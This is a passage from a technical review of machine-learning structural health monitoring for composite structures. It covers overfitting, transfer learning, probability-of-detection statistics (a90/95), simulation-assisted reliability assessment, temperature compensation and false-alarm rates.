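A model can also overfit to the damage positions in its training data. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the Open Guided Waves plate, whose 28 disc positions form seven groups of four. In one test, they held out a whole group near a corner and trained four standard types of neural network on positions in the other six. The networks' estimates of the disc's location were off by 164–258 mm on average on a 500 mm wide plate, enough to send a technician to the wrong part of the structure.

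The researchers' own method uses two networks. The first estimates the position from the changes along the 66 paths between sensors, and the second predicts those changes from a position. Software then shifts the estimated position in 60 small steps to make the predicted changes match the measured ones, and keeps the position that matches best. In the corner test, the method reduced the average error from 127 to 41 mm. In a harder test with two groups held out, the error fell from 84 to 64 mm overall but rose from 37 to 59 mm in one of the groups.

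They also tried RAPID, which maps damage without machine learning, and used it in much the same way as Sellami and colleagues. RAPID has a setting for how far each path's influence spreads, and two neighbouring values performed almost equally well on the six positions used for tuning, with errors of 54 and 61 mm. In the held-out corner, the value with the 54 mm tuning error gave an error of 169 mm, while the other gave 69 mm. Six positions were too few to choose between them, and the same weakness affects any neural network tuned on so little data.

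### Carrying learning over from simulation or another structure

Kapuria and Abhishek trained their autoencoder mainly on simulations and used measurements only for the final adjustment. This approach, called transfer learning, can also apply what a model has learned from one structure to another.

In one study, researchers simulated 198 signals from aluminium plates, most of them with a notch, and added six levels of random noise to each, which gave 1,188 signals for training and testing an autoencoder. They then froze the part of the autoencoder that compresses the signals and adjusted the rest with 168 measured signals. On 24 other measured signals, R² was 0.96 for damage location and 0.99 for damage size. When they trained the same network on the measured signals alone, R² was only 0.52 and 0.81. The simulations clearly helped, even though they modelled notches rather than the attached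 blocks used in the measurements.

Another 26 measured signals came from block sizes and positions that were absent from the earlier data. For these, R² for location fell to 0.89, which means that the typical error rose from about 19% to 33% of the standard deviation of the true positions. Test cases that resemble the training data can make a model seem much more accurate than it is, although this comparison comes from one aluminium plate.

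Pinello and colleagues ran 12 tests of transfer learning, eight between composite plates of different materials and four between sensor layouts on the same plate. They first compressed the signals from the original and new plate or layout together, keeping the main patterns of variation. They then trained a network to locate damage using data from the original plate or layout, and retrained its last layers with half of the data from the new one.

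Without compression or retraining, the networks' typical errors were 34–55 mm across the plate and 32–102 mm along it. Always guessing the middle would give errors of about 37 mm across and 30 mm along for the 16 tape positions in the circular sensor layout. Networks moved to a new material did about as badly or worse in that layout. After the full procedure, the errors fell to 0.4–13 mm across and 0.3–4.6 mm along. Adding compression to retraining reduced 22 of the 24 error figures.

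The small errors do not show how well the networks would locate damage in a new position. The researchers had only one reading for each tape position and made 100 noisy versions of it. For the new plate or layout, they retrained the networks on a random half of these versions and then tested them on the full set. The networks had therefore almost certainly seen every test position before. The comparison with ordinary retraining is still useful because both methods had this advantage. An operator who wanted to repeat the procedure on a wing would first need readings with damage at each position of interest.

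Noisy copies of readings are not always harmful. Marinho and colleagues had an average error of 9.85% when they added one copy for each impact in their main test, and about 10% with the original readings alone. To be safe, a builder should still split the data first and make copies only within the training set.

### A checklist for judging a dataset

- **Damaged structures:** How many separate structures and separate damage sites does it contain? Thousands of readings from one panel are still one panel.
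- **Type of damage:** Is the damage real, attached or simulated? If it is real, did someone confirm its size with an independent scan?
- **Match to the structure:** Do the material, thickness, stiffeners, joints and sensor spacing match those of the structure that the monitor will protect?
- **Sound readings:** Do they cover the temperatures, loads and sensor ageing expected in service, so that the effects of distribution shift are visible?
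- **Before and after:** Does each structure appear both sound and damaged, with undamaged control structures measured on the same days?
- **Split:** Are the test structures or damage sites absent from training? Did the builder split the data before making noisy copies or several pictures of one signal?
- **Tuning:** Did the builder choose the settings without using the test data, and on enough cases to tell good settings from bad ones?
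- **Simple comparison:** Does the model beat a trivial rule, such as always naming the middle of the plate?
- **Missing data:** Does the dataset record failed sensors and discarded readings? Pinello and colleagues lost one of their six combinations of plate and sensor layout when the sensor network failed during testing, and a monitor in service will lose sensors too.

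## Measuring what size of damage the monitor detects

Once a builder has test data from separate damaged structures, the next step is to find how large damage must be for the monitor to detect it reliably. Engineers express this as the probability of detection (POD), the chance that the monitor raises an alarm when damage of a given size is present. The standard method comes from *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US military handbook on inspection equipment, which the US Department of Defense revalidated in a 2018 notice, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment*. According to the handbook, a test should establish the largest crack that the equipment can miss, not the smallest it can find. Detecting one 5 mm delamination does not show that the monitor will reliably detect a 30 mm one.

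### From a straight line to a detection curve

The method starts with a set of damage sites. At each one, the builder measures the true size, *a*, with an independent scan, records the damage index, and then fits a straight line to the results:

index = β₀ + β₁*a* + ε

Here β₀ is the index at zero size, β₁ is its rise per millimetre, and ε is random scatter with standard deviation τ. Scatter arises because two delaminations of the same size rarely produce the same index. They may differ in depth or shape, or the glue under the sensors may differ.

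The monitor raises an alarm when the index exceeds the threshold, *h*. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the chance of an alarm is:

POD(*a*) = Φ((β₀ + β₁*a* − *h*) / τ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. It equals 50% at *z* = 0 and 90% at *z* = 1.28. The size that the monitor detects 90% of the time, called a90, is therefore:

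a90 = (*h* − β₀ + 1.28τ) / β₁

An illustrative monitor has an average damage index of 0.02 + 0.03 × damage size in millimetres, with a scatter of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, its a90, the damage size it detects 90% of the time, is (0.5 − 0.02 + 0.128) / 0.03, or 20.3 mm. With a threshold of 0.3, a90 is 13.6 mm.

| Damage size | POD with threshold 0.5 | POD with threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.05% | 10% |
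| 10 mm | 4% | 58% |
| 15 mm | 38% | 96% |
| 20 mm | 88% | 99.9% |
| 25 mm | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |

A monitor with a lower threshold detects smaller damage but raises more false alarms, so comparing two monitors' detection curves is fair only if their false-alarm rates are equal.

The calculation assumes that the index rises in a straight line with damage size, that the scatter is the same at every size and that the readings are independent. If the plot is curved, engineers often take the logarithm of the size, the index or both, and keep whichever version gives the straightest line. Readings that reach the recorder's maximum or disappear into noise need a fitting method that allows for the missing values, because an ordinary fit would treat the maximum as the true signal.

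### Why a90/95 is larger than a90

The example assumes the line and the scatter are known exactly. In practice, the builder estimates both from a limited number of damage sites, and another set would give a slightly different line. The best estimate of a90 is too small about half the time, so engineers add a margin and quote a90/95, which would be larger than the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments.

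Suppose the line in the example came from 40 separate damage sites, with sizes evenly spaced from 5 to 30 mm. The usual large-sample formula gives an a90/95 of about 21.5 mm at the 0.5 threshold and 14.9 mm at the 0.3 threshold, each a little over 1 mm larger than the corresponding a90. With 160 sites, this margin would halve, but a90 would stay about the same because delaminations of equal size would still produce different signals. The margin can be larger in real data. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) includes a portable inspection of bolt holes in which a90/95 is about a quarter larger than a90.

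### Hit-or-miss data and sample sizes

Some monitors report only whether they have found damage. The builder then records each damage site as a hit or a miss and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, commonly the logistic curve:

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁*a*

Hit-or-miss data contain less information than a continuous signal. With a threshold of 0.5, an index of 0.49 and an index of 0.05 both count as misses, although the first was nearly a detection. The handbook therefore recommends at least 60 damage sites for hit-or-miss data, compared with at least 40 when the equipment gives a continuous signal. It adds that 120 hit-or-miss results give a significantly more precise curve. AFGROW, which publishes guidance on crack growth, warns that the confidence bounds rely on large-sample theory and cannot be trusted below some minimum number of results.

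Most of the damage in a test set should be in the size range where the POD rises, because damage that the equipment always finds or always misses adds little information. The handbook recommends spacing the sizes evenly in millimetres and warns that test sets tend to include too many large flaws. Impact energy is a poor guide to the size of a delamination, so whoever builds the set must scan each panel to know whether the set contains enough small damage. The set should also include at least three times as many undamaged sites as damaged ones.

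NASA has a simpler test that uses 29 specimens with flaws of the same size. If the true POD were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 flaws would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Finding all 29 therefore shows with 95% confidence that the POD is above 90%, but only for flaws of that size.

Published values of a90/95 need checking even for well-established inspections. A paper published by ICAF, an international committee on aeronautical fatigue, describes a NASA survey of the standard flaw sizes that NASA programmes had used for decades. Inspections did not detect most of these sizes as reliably as NASA had reported. The simple analysis methods of the 1970s had produced sizes that were too small by modern standards.

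### Why the method does not carry over directly to monitors

An inspector can get 40 independent results by moving one probe over 40 cracks and measuring each crack once. A monitor's sensors stay in place, so 40 independent results require 40 damaged structures, or at least 40 separate combinations of damage and sensors. Even structures built to the same drawing differ once they have sensors. Müller and colleagues, cited by Falcetelli and colleagues, found that manufacturing and installation vary too much for truly identical sensor-equipped structures to be feasible.

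Repeated readings of the same panels add little information when most of the variance is between panels. Suppose ten panels supply 40 readings each, and 80% of the variance in the index comes from differences between panels. For estimating the average index, the 400 readings are equivalent to only 400 / (1 + 39 × 0.8), or about 12, independent ones. A standard POD program that treats them as 400 independent results would give an a90/95 far too close to a90.

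The same mistake exaggerates the benefit of repeated readings in service. Four independent readings, each with a 90% chance of detection, would all miss a delamination once in 10,000 cases. But if one delamination in ten lies out of the sensors' reach, the monitor will miss one in ten no matter how many readings it takes.

Location and shape also affect detection, so a curve based on size alone may average very different cases. Suppose 80% of damage occurs where the monitor detects 99% of it, and 20% occurs near a stiffener where it detects only 54%. The average POD is 90%, but the monitor misses almost half of the damage near the stiffener. The handbook illustrates a similar error with data from four engine disks. Pooling them gave an average curve, with an a90/95 of about 3.4 mm, that did not represent any of the disks.

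Damage size is ambiguous in a laminate. The handbook calls for a size measure for which flaws with similar values produce similar signals. Two delaminations with the same area may produce different signals if one is long and narrow and the other is round, or if one is near the surface and the other is in the middle. A builder should at least publish separate curves for the main locations and types of damage, and use the worst relevant curve in the safety case.

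Some other influences on detection are weak or absent in portable inspection. Portable equipment is kept in a controlled store between uses, whereas a monitor's sensors spend years on the structure. Xia and colleagues say that a POD figure must be as valid after ten years of flight as on the day of installation, and that tests must cover the full range of temperatures at which the monitor will take readings.

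### Statistical methods for repeated readings

Xia and colleagues describe two ways to calculate POD from repeated readings of growing damage. The simpler one keeps a single number from each structure, which is the size of the damage when the index first exceeded the threshold. The POD at any size is then the proportion of structures expected to have raised an alarm by the time the damage reached that size. If the detection sizes follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then:

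POD(*a*) = Φ((*a* − *m*) / *s*)

The researchers applied this to 13 cracks growing in beams like those in helicopter frames, monitored with piezoelectric sensors. The monitor detected the cracks at lengths of 4.35–6.5 mm, with a mean of 5.43 mm and a standard deviation of 0.68 mm. This gives an a90 of 5.43 + 1.28 × 0.68, or 6.3 mm. The calculation for a90/95 uses 2.155 instead of 1.28, a value taken from a statistical table for 13 results, and gives 6.9 mm.

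The other method fits a separate line to each structure and estimates how the lines vary:

index = β₀ᵢ + β₁ᵢ(*a* − *ā*) + ε

Each structure, *i*, has its own intercept and slope, and *ā* is the average damage size in the data. At size *a*, the total variance of the index is:

σ₀² + (*a* − *ā*)²σ₁² + 2(*a* − *ā*)ρσ₀σ₁ + σ_ε²

The standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁ describe how much the intercepts and slopes differ between structures, ρ is the correlation between them, and σ_ε is the scatter around each structure's own line. The POD formula is the same as before, except that it now uses the average line and this total variance. Better estimates of σ₀ and σ₁ require more panels, because more readings from one panel improve only the estimate of σ_ε.

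The researchers compared the methods on three sets of tests, all of them on fatigue cracks in metal:

| Sensor | Cracks | a90/95 from detection sizes, normal distribution | Range with six distributions | a90/95 from separate lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piezoelectric discs | 13 | 6.9 mm | 6.7–8.2 mm | 6.6 mm |
| Carbon-nanotube film | 19 | 1.7 mm | 1.6–6.9 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Vacuum channels | 10 | 3.0 mm | 3.0–4.5 mm | 2.4 mm |

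Some of the distributions fitted poorly, including the one that produced 6.9 mm for the nanotube film. With small samples, however, several distributions are often plausible, and Xia and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the largest a90/95 unless there is a physical reason to prefer another. The method based on separate lines gives smaller values, partly because it estimates the exact point at which the index crosses the threshold, whereas real monitors detect damage only at the next reading.

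Fitting separate lines also requires more decisions, such as which readings to include and whether to take logarithms. For the ten cracks under vacuum sensors, it gave a lower bound on POD that peaked at 99% for cracks of about 3.1 mm and then, oddly, fell as the cracks grew. This happened because the slopes varied so much that, under the model, there was a small chance of the index falling with crack length. For a small test programme, the method based on detection sizes is easier to carry out and defend.

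Both methods suit disbonds or delaminations that grow under repeated load. Impact damage is more difficult because it can appear at full size in a single blow and not grow afterward. Its size at the first alarm then depends on how hard the tester hit the panel, not on the monitor's sensitivity. It is safer to damage many panels once each and use one reading from each in the handbook's method. If a builder instead struck each panel repeatedly with rising energy and took readings after every blow, the result would apply to accumulated damage, which may differ from the damage caused by one hard impact.

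SAE International, which publishes aerospace standards, issued guidance on this kind of test in 2025 as ARP6821. Its committee included some of the researchers who wrote the 2026 paper. The paper's methods cover a sensor near a crack that grows in a known direction. Monitoring wide areas will need other methods, according to the paper.

### When a neural network produces the index

The statistics require only a single number that rises with damage, which a neural network can in principle supply. The error in an autoencoder's rebuilt signal already has this form. A classifier with separate outputs for "undamaged", "delamination" and "disbond" needs a rule to combine them into one number, such as one minus the output for "undamaged".

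Such an output lies between 0 and 1 and flattens near both ends, so a straight line fits it badly. One remedy is to convert each output, *p*, to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Falcetelli and colleagues recommend this conversion for damage indices that do not rise in a straight line. The other remedy is to apply the threshold and analyse the results as hits and misses. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026), which applies POD to a learned detector, describes how a threshold converts a continuous signal into hits and misses. That detector is for visible cracks in steel, so its results cannot be used to determine a detection size for delaminations.

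Neither remedy helps if the monitor's output does not depend on damage size. A network trained only to separate sound from damaged panels will not necessarily give a higher score to a 30 mm delamination than to a 15 mm one. It may also give a low score to damage larger than any in its training data. The builder should plot the output against damage size and test the monitor on the largest damage as well as on sizes near the expected a90.

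If the builder trains or tunes the network on the test structures, the scatter will be too small and the a90/95 too low. Retraining also changes the index, even if the sensors and threshold stay the same. The handbook says that the software in a demonstration should be the version planned for use. A POD curve therefore applies only to the trained version of the network that was tested, and a new version needs a new test.

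### Simulating a disbond in an aircraft tail

Testing dozens of full-size composite structures is rarely affordable, so some researchers have tried to calculate POD by simulation alone. In *Reliability Analysis of an Ultrasonic Guided Wave Based Structural Health Monitoring System*, Ochoa, Groves and Benedictus (2017) modelled a panel from the torsion box, the main load-carrying part inside a horizontal tail. The carbon-fibre thermoplastic panel measured 790 by 996 mm and had six stringers and two ribs. The damage was a disbond under the fourth stringer, of the kind that an impact of about 50 joules might cause. The manufacturer considered this location critical, and the researchers took 20 mm as the critical length of the disbond.

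The researchers simulated the panel undamaged and with disbonds of 5 to 50 mm. They also varied the guided-wave frequency, the position of the disc that sent the waves and the share of that disc still bonded to the panel. This gave 168 cases, six of which served as baselines. Because a simulation produces the same result every time, they made 20 copies of each of the other 162 results, with random errors added to the damage index. Together with the originals, this gave 3,402 values for each pair of discs, and the researchers counted how many exceeded the threshold.

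With the sending disc fully bonded, the network detected the 20 mm disbond with a probability of 1.0 at 112 kHz and 0.65 at 198 kHz. The researchers suggest that the shorter waves at 198 kHz interacted less strongly with the disbond. Higher frequencies therefore do not necessarily improve sensitivity, although one might expect them to from the half-wavelength rule of thumb.

These figures are for the best pair of discs, not for an alarm rule that combines all the pairs. In service, nobody would know in advance which pair would respond best to a disbond in an unexpected place. A rule that triggers an alarm when any pair signals damage would detect at least as much damage as the best pair alone, but it would also include the false alarms from every pair.

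Detaching a quarter of the sending disc's bonded area disturbed the waves about as much as the damage did, and the index no longer separated the different sizes of disbond. In one pair of discs, the calculated POD for disbonds shorter than 20 mm rose above 80% at both frequencies, and for the 20 mm disbond it exceeded 90%. The partly detached disc caused this rise, not greater sensitivity to damage. In service, many of these alarms would send technicians to look for damage that was too small to matter or did not exist.

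The study shows that simulation can help choose frequencies and find weaknesses, but its POD figures are not evidence of reliability in service. The 3,402 values come from only 162 simulated cases. The random errors were proportional to the index, which was zero for a sound panel with a fully bonded disc, so that panel could never raise a false alarm in the simulation, although a real one can. The researchers took the size of the errors from work on small aluminium samples, which may vary less than a stiffened composite panel.

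### Testing impact damage from flat panels to stiffened ones

Yue and Aliabadi, in *Hierarchical approach for uncertainty quantification and reliability assessment*, used real impact damage, starting with small carbon-fibre panels and moving on to large stiffened ones. Their approach has four steps: place the sensors, measure the noise on the undamaged structure, measure how well damage is detected, and measure the errors in locating it. It uses statistics, not a neural network, to decide whether a reading is abnormal.

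A search algorithm looks for the sensor layout in which the most useful wave paths cover each part of the panel. Coverage also determines how well the monitor works after a sensor fails. Losing one sensor reduced the number of paths near it from three to zero in one layout with four sensors, and from 14 to six with eight sensors.

The software first finds the largest difference between the current signal and the baseline on each path. For each point on the panel, it then averages these differences over all the paths that cover the point, which reduces random noise. The damage index for the whole panel is the median of these averages. The monitor therefore raises an alarm only if half the panel has unusually high values, so it may miss mild damage in a corner with few paths.

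Yue and Aliabadi made barely visible impact damage with a falling weight and confirmed it with a hand-held ultrasonic scanner. The table gives the share of readings after damage that raised an alarm:

| Structure | Impacts | At 50 kHz | At 250 or 300 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel, 300 × 225 mm | Three at one point, 4.8–7.8 joules | 100% | 100% |
| Flat panel of woven fibre, same size | Four in one region, 12 joules each | 100% | 95% |
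| Three flat panels of a third laminate, same size | One per panel, 20 joules | 100% | 82% and 54% on two of the panels |
| Panel with one stiffener, 500 × 250 mm | One at the stiffener's foot, 30 joules | 100% | 100% |
| Two large panels, each with four carbon-fibre stiffeners and three aluminium ones | Two on one and three on the other, 20–35 joules | 100% | 100% |

Each large panel had 24 sensors in two sections, and each section measured 527 by 940 mm. The study provides evidence that the method works with real damage beside real stiffeners, which simulations and attached masses cannot provide. Detection rates can differ greatly between nominally identical panels. At 250 kHz, the monitor detected the impact in 82% of readings on one panel but only 54% on another with the same laminate, sensor layout and impact energy.

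The researchers call these shares POD, but they come from repeated readings of a few impacts. The tests used eight initially undamaged structures, and at 50 kHz the monitor detected the first damage in all eight. Later impacts on the same panel do not test detection separately, because the index was already above the threshold. If the eight were a random sample of the structures and damage the monitor would meet in service, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the POD is at least 69%.

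The results also do not show what size of damage the monitor detects. Yue and Aliabadi argue that plotting detection against damage size is impractical for impact damage because shape, position and material matter too, and they propose testing the worst realistic case instead. That is reasonable if everyone agrees on the worst case. But a manufacturer who wants to replace an inspection with a monitor still has to know the largest damage the monitor could miss, because the structure must carry its required load with that damage present.

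All the tests took place in laboratories. The large panels were in a room without temperature control, but the temperature only varied between 22 and 27°C. The printed formula for POD divides the number of correct alarms by the total number of alarms. It should divide by the number of readings taken with damage present, and the reported results are consistent with this corrected formula.

### Combining tests with simulation

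Model-assisted POD uses simulations so that a test programme needs fewer damaged structures. Falcetelli and colleagues describe two main forms. In one, the builder compares signals from artificial and real damage in a few cases, then uses that relationship to estimate real-damage signals from a larger set of artificial results. In the other, a physical model predicts how the signal changes with damage size, location and other factors, and the builder adds noise measured in experiments.

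The line-fitting method of Xia and colleagues can formally combine the two sources. Simulations and earlier tests give initial estimates of the average slope and the variation between structures, along with the uncertainty in each. The method then uses Bayesian statistics to update these estimates with readings from a few damaged structures. If a90/95 remains far above a90, the builder needs more tests or better prior evidence.

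Such methods are most likely to go wrong when the model omits a source of scatter. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 and a scatter of 0.1 gave an a90 of 20.3 mm. A simulation that included only half the scatter would give 18.1 mm. Running more simulated cases would not reveal the error, but could make the estimate look more certain.

A safer combination is to record readings from the real structure over a long period while it is undamaged, then add the simulated effect of damage to them. Falcetelli and colleagues describe a pipe-monitoring study by Liu and colleagues that did this. The recordings include real temperature changes and any sensor drift, so the model only has to supply the effect of damage. The approach could suit aircraft and turbine blades, where readings from undamaged structures are plentiful, but the monitor's developers would still have to check the simulated effect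 against real delaminations in the same kind of structure.

Simulations can also map POD across a structure, which helps with sensor placement. This takes many runs, because each location needs several damage sizes and each size needs several shapes. Researchers therefore often train a fast approximate model on a limited number of detailed simulations. The approximate model adds another source of error, so they should keep some detailed simulations out of its training to check it.

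### Measuring errors in location and size

A monitor that estimates the location of damage needs a separate test of that ability. The simplest measure is the distance between the estimated and true positions. From a set of tests, the builder can calculate the probability of localisation, which is the share of estimates that fall within a chosen limit, such as 50 mm, of the true position. That limit should match the area a technician can reasonably scan after an alarm.

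Yue and Aliabadi separate error into trueness, the distance from the true position to the average estimate, and precision, the spread of the estimates. On the first flat panel, the average estimate was about 33 mm from the impact. Taking more readings would not correct this error, because it comes from the method or its assumptions and not from random noise.

The paper measures precision as the area of an ellipse meant to contain 95% of the estimates. If the standard deviations along the ellipse's two axes are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the correct area is π × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × 5.99. The paper's formula uses the square root of 5.99 instead, which makes the area about 2.4 times too small.

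The best frequency for detecting damage may not be the best for locating it. On the small panel with one stiffener, the monitor detected the damage in every reading at both frequencies, but located it more accurately at 250 kHz. On the three flat panels of the third laminate, 50 kHz was better for both tasks.

Sometimes the exact position of damage matters less than whether it is in a critical zone. Yue and Aliabadi use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that damage is in such a zone when the estimated position falls there. Their example zone covers about 13% of a flat panel. Suppose the estimate falls in the zone 90% of the time when the damage is there and 10% of the time when it is elsewhere. If damage is equally likely at every point on the panel, an estimate inside the zone is right only 58% of the time, because damage outside is much more common. Yue and Aliabadi's own probabilities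 come from impacts at just three positions, two of them inside the zone, so they illustrate the method but do not establish its accuracy.

Size estimates have received less attention. Falcetelli and colleagues found no case study that had developed a measure of sizing reliability for permanently installed monitors. Schubert Kabban and Derriso suggest using the root-mean-square error, since about 95% of true sizes should lie within twice this error of the estimate. If the error is 4 mm and the estimate is 20 mm, the true size could be 28 mm, so the estimate can't rule out damage above a repair limit of 25 mm. They also recommend checking for ranges where the model fits badly, because a small average error can hide large errors for the few biggest delaminations.

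Underestimating damage is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. For automated ultrasonic inspection, engineers therefore calculate a 95% safety limit against undersizing from a straight-line fit between measured and true sizes. A monitor's builder could calculate the same limit using damaged structures that the model has not seen. The calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and equal scatter at all sizes, and neither assumption is certain to hold for a neural network trained mostly on small delaminations.

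## Setting the alarm threshold and limiting false alarms

In the previous section's example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the damage size that the monitor detects 90% of the time from 20.3 to 13.6 mm. How low an operator can set the threshold depends on how much the damage index varies while the structure is sound. The index varies little in a laboratory at constant temperature, but on a wing or a turbine blade, weather and operation keep changing the signals, sometimes as much as damage does.

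### How weather and operation change the signals

Temperature is the strongest environmental influence on ultrasonic monitors, according to Falcetelli and colleagues. A laminate expands and changes stiffness as it warms, so the waves arrive at a different time. If a 250 kHz wave travels 300 mm at 5,290 metres per second, the speed Sellami and colleagues measured, and warmth slows it by an illustrative 1%, it arrives 0.57 microseconds late, about a seventh of a cycle. The correlation index, which is zero for identical signals, then rises to about 0.38 even though the panel is undamaged. On a path twice as long, the delay doubles and the index reaches about 1.2.

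Temperature also changes the strength of the signal. Torres-Arredondo, Sierra-Pérez and Cabanes (2025), in *An optimal baseline selection methodology for data-driven damage detection and temperature compensation*, heated a 1.7 mm thick composite plate to about 60°C in an oven. The signal weakened at two sensors and strengthened at a third, so no single scaling factor would have corrected all three. Wetting the surface also changed the shape of the signal considerably, so a monitor that takes readings in the rain needs baselines from a wet structure.

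Load also has an effect, and an aircraft's load differs between take-off, cruise and manoeuvres. On a turbine, wind and rotor speed change how the blades vibrate. These effects are a particular problem for monitors that track natural frequencies. In *A full scale wind turbine blade monitoring campaign*, Dervilis, McGugan and Branner damaged a 52-metre blade in stages during fatigue tests and found that its lower vibration modes were not sensitive to small damage.

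Some alarms have a real cause other than blade damage. *Failure classification of wind turbine operational conditions using hybrid machine learning* (Machado, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) uses vibrations of a 6.7 kW turbine to distinguish normal operation from other conditions, including ice on the rotor. *Blade Vibrations as a Turbine-Level Health Indicator*, written by Takhmazova (2026) for a monitoring company, describes a case in which a neural network flagged unusual blade vibrations months before inspectors found wear in the drivetrain during a routine inspection. The owner would want to know about either problem, but a crew sent to look for a crack in the blade would not find one.

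### Corrections and the damage they can hide

The simplest correction is to record baseline signals from the undamaged structure in many conditions, then compare each new signal with the baseline from the most similar conditions. Torres-Arredondo and colleagues refine this method. They first convert each signal into a smaller set of numbers that describe its content at different times and scales. They then sort the baselines into groups with the help of a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar signals close together. Finally, they build a separate statistical model of the undamaged plate for each group. They report that the method detected all the damage in their experiment.

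Baseline matching can hide damage if the software searches the whole library for the closest signal. A delamination may delay a wave as a higher temperature does, and the software would then choose a warm baseline and report a low damage index. Choosing the baseline by measured temperature avoids this, but the library must be large enough to cover each combination of conditions. Five temperatures, three moisture levels and four loads require 60 sets of baselines.

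Signal stretching needs fewer baselines. The software stretches or compresses the time axis of the new signal, *x*(*t*), by a small factor, α, and keeps the value that gives the best match with the baseline:

corrected signal = *x*(*t*(1 + α))

In the example of the slowed wave, an α of about 1% removes the delay on both the short and the long path. This correction does not fix changes in the wave's strength like those in the heated plate. Wave speed in a laminate may also change by different proportions in different directions, so one factor may not suit every path. Falcetelli and colleagues cite newer methods that account for this, and others that work with temperature changes of up to 70°C.

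Stretching could hide widespread fatigue, because fatigue also slows the waves. The early fatigue that Ahmed and Banerjee followed appeared as a shift in the tail of the signal, and stretching could remove much of such a shift. A builder can guard against this by comparing α with the measured temperature. Any stretch that the temperature does not explain is worth investigating.

Principal component analysis (PCA) removes trends that many measurements share. Let **x** be a row of measurements from one reading, after subtracting the average for the sound structure. The columns of a matrix **P** hold the few directions in which sound readings vary most. The software removes the part of **x** that lies along those directions and adds up the squares of what remains:

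index = **x**(**I** − **PP**ᵀ)**x**ᵀ

Here **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves **x** unchanged, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Suppose a monitor has two paths, and temperature always changes both by the same amount. If damage changes only the first path by one unit, the correction removes half of the squared change and the index is 0.5. If damage changes both paths by one unit, the index is zero. PCA therefore removes the effect of any damage that changes the paths in the same pattern as the weather does, however severe the damage is.

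An autoencoder can learn more complicated variation, such as a temperature effect that depends on load. However, if the structure already had a delamination during training, the network learns that delamination as normal. A very flexible network may also reconstruct damaged signals accurately, which keeps the damage index low. Regular retraining on recent readings can also cause the network to adapt to damage that grows slowly.

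Falcetelli and colleagues describe a neural network, adapted from a model for audio, that outperformed both baseline matching and stretching. Fewer false alarms alone would not justify such a correction, since one that removed every change, including those caused by damage, would also eliminate false alarms. The builder should therefore apply the correction to readings from damaged structures at several temperatures and measure the probability of detection again.

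### An autoencoder that stores no baseline signals

Several methods avoid comparison with earlier signals. One compares signals from similar paths on the same structure at the same time, so that temperature affects both alike, but it assumes that the material is the same along each path. *Baseline-free Damage Detection and Localization on Composite Structures with Unsupervised Kolmogorov-Arnold Autoencoder* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an autoencoder whose connections are adjustable curves rather than single weights. The autoencoder reconstructs each new signal as if the structure were undamaged, and the reconstruction error is the damage index for that path.

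The method still needs recordings of the undamaged structure, so the name "baseline-free" is misleading. For their main test, the researchers cut a 2,440 by 1,000 mm section from a glass-fibre turbine blade. They glued 28 piezoelectric discs to a 38 mm thick, foam-cored part of the section and divided that part into six areas. They recorded the undamaged section 43 times, using 34 recordings for training and nine to set the thresholds. Each area's threshold was the 95th percentile of its path indices, and the monitor reported damage when the 95th percentile of a new reading exceeded it.

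The test used a patch of wave-absorbing adhesive to simulate damage. The monitor detected patches 35, 25 and 15 mm across, and in the examples shown, areas without a patch stayed below their thresholds. Across eight positions, the typical location error was 14.2 mm and the largest was about 32 mm. RAPID, the conventional mapping method, had an error of 42.4 mm. But RAPID's estimates all fell on grid points spaced 120 mm apart, and each was exactly 30 mm from the true position along both axes, so the comparison may exaggerate the new method's advantage.

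The second test used a composite plate measuring 450 by 450 by 3 mm with 16 discs. The method detected and located four drilled holes, each 12 mm across. A hole is real damage, but it scatters waves differently from a delamination. Liao and colleagues leave the effect of temperature to future work and do not report a false-alarm rate. Nine undamaged recordings would be too few to estimate one precisely. Even if nine separate recordings had all stayed below the threshold, the true rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

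### Counting false alarms

In the example monitor, the index averages 0.02 on a sound structure, with a scatter of 0.1. If the scatter follows a bell curve, the false-alarm rate at threshold *h* is:

1 − Φ((*h* − 0.02) / 0.1)

The table applies this to a fleet that produces 2,000 readings a day from undamaged structures. The last two columns use the detection formula from the previous section.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms in the fleet | Detection of 15 mm damage | a90 |
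|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 72 a day | 99.7% | 10.3 mm |
| 0.3 | 0.26% | 5 a day | 96% | 13.6 mm |
| 0.4 | 0.007% | 1 a week | 76% | 16.9 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.00008% | 1 in 630 days | 38% | 20.3 mm |

The figure of 630 days is probably far too optimistic because it depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, and real scatter usually has more large values than that curve predicts. Suppose one reading in 100 comes from unusual conditions, such as heavy rain, in which the scatter doubles to 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the fleet would have a false alarm about every six days, or 100 times as often. At 0.3, false alarms would rise only from about five to seven a day.

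False alarms also tend to come in groups. If a cold spell raised the average index by 0.2 across the whole fleet, the threshold of 0.5 would produce five false alarms a day until the weather changed. The operator also could not easily confirm the original estimate, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is as low as 0.00008% would take about 3.8 million independent readings without a false alarm, which is five years of the fleet's data.

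A moderate threshold is easier to check. *An Edge-Computing Reference Architecture for Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) describes a detector for bridges with a default threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the median. If readings follow a normal distribution, 0.62% of them should trigger false alarms. On a sound bridge at 7–26°C, the detector raised 23 false alarms in 4,136 readings, or 0.56%. A different neural network had a rate of 5.9% on the same bridge, so the choice of model mattered more than the weather. These results come from one bridge during one spring and are not direct evidence about composites.

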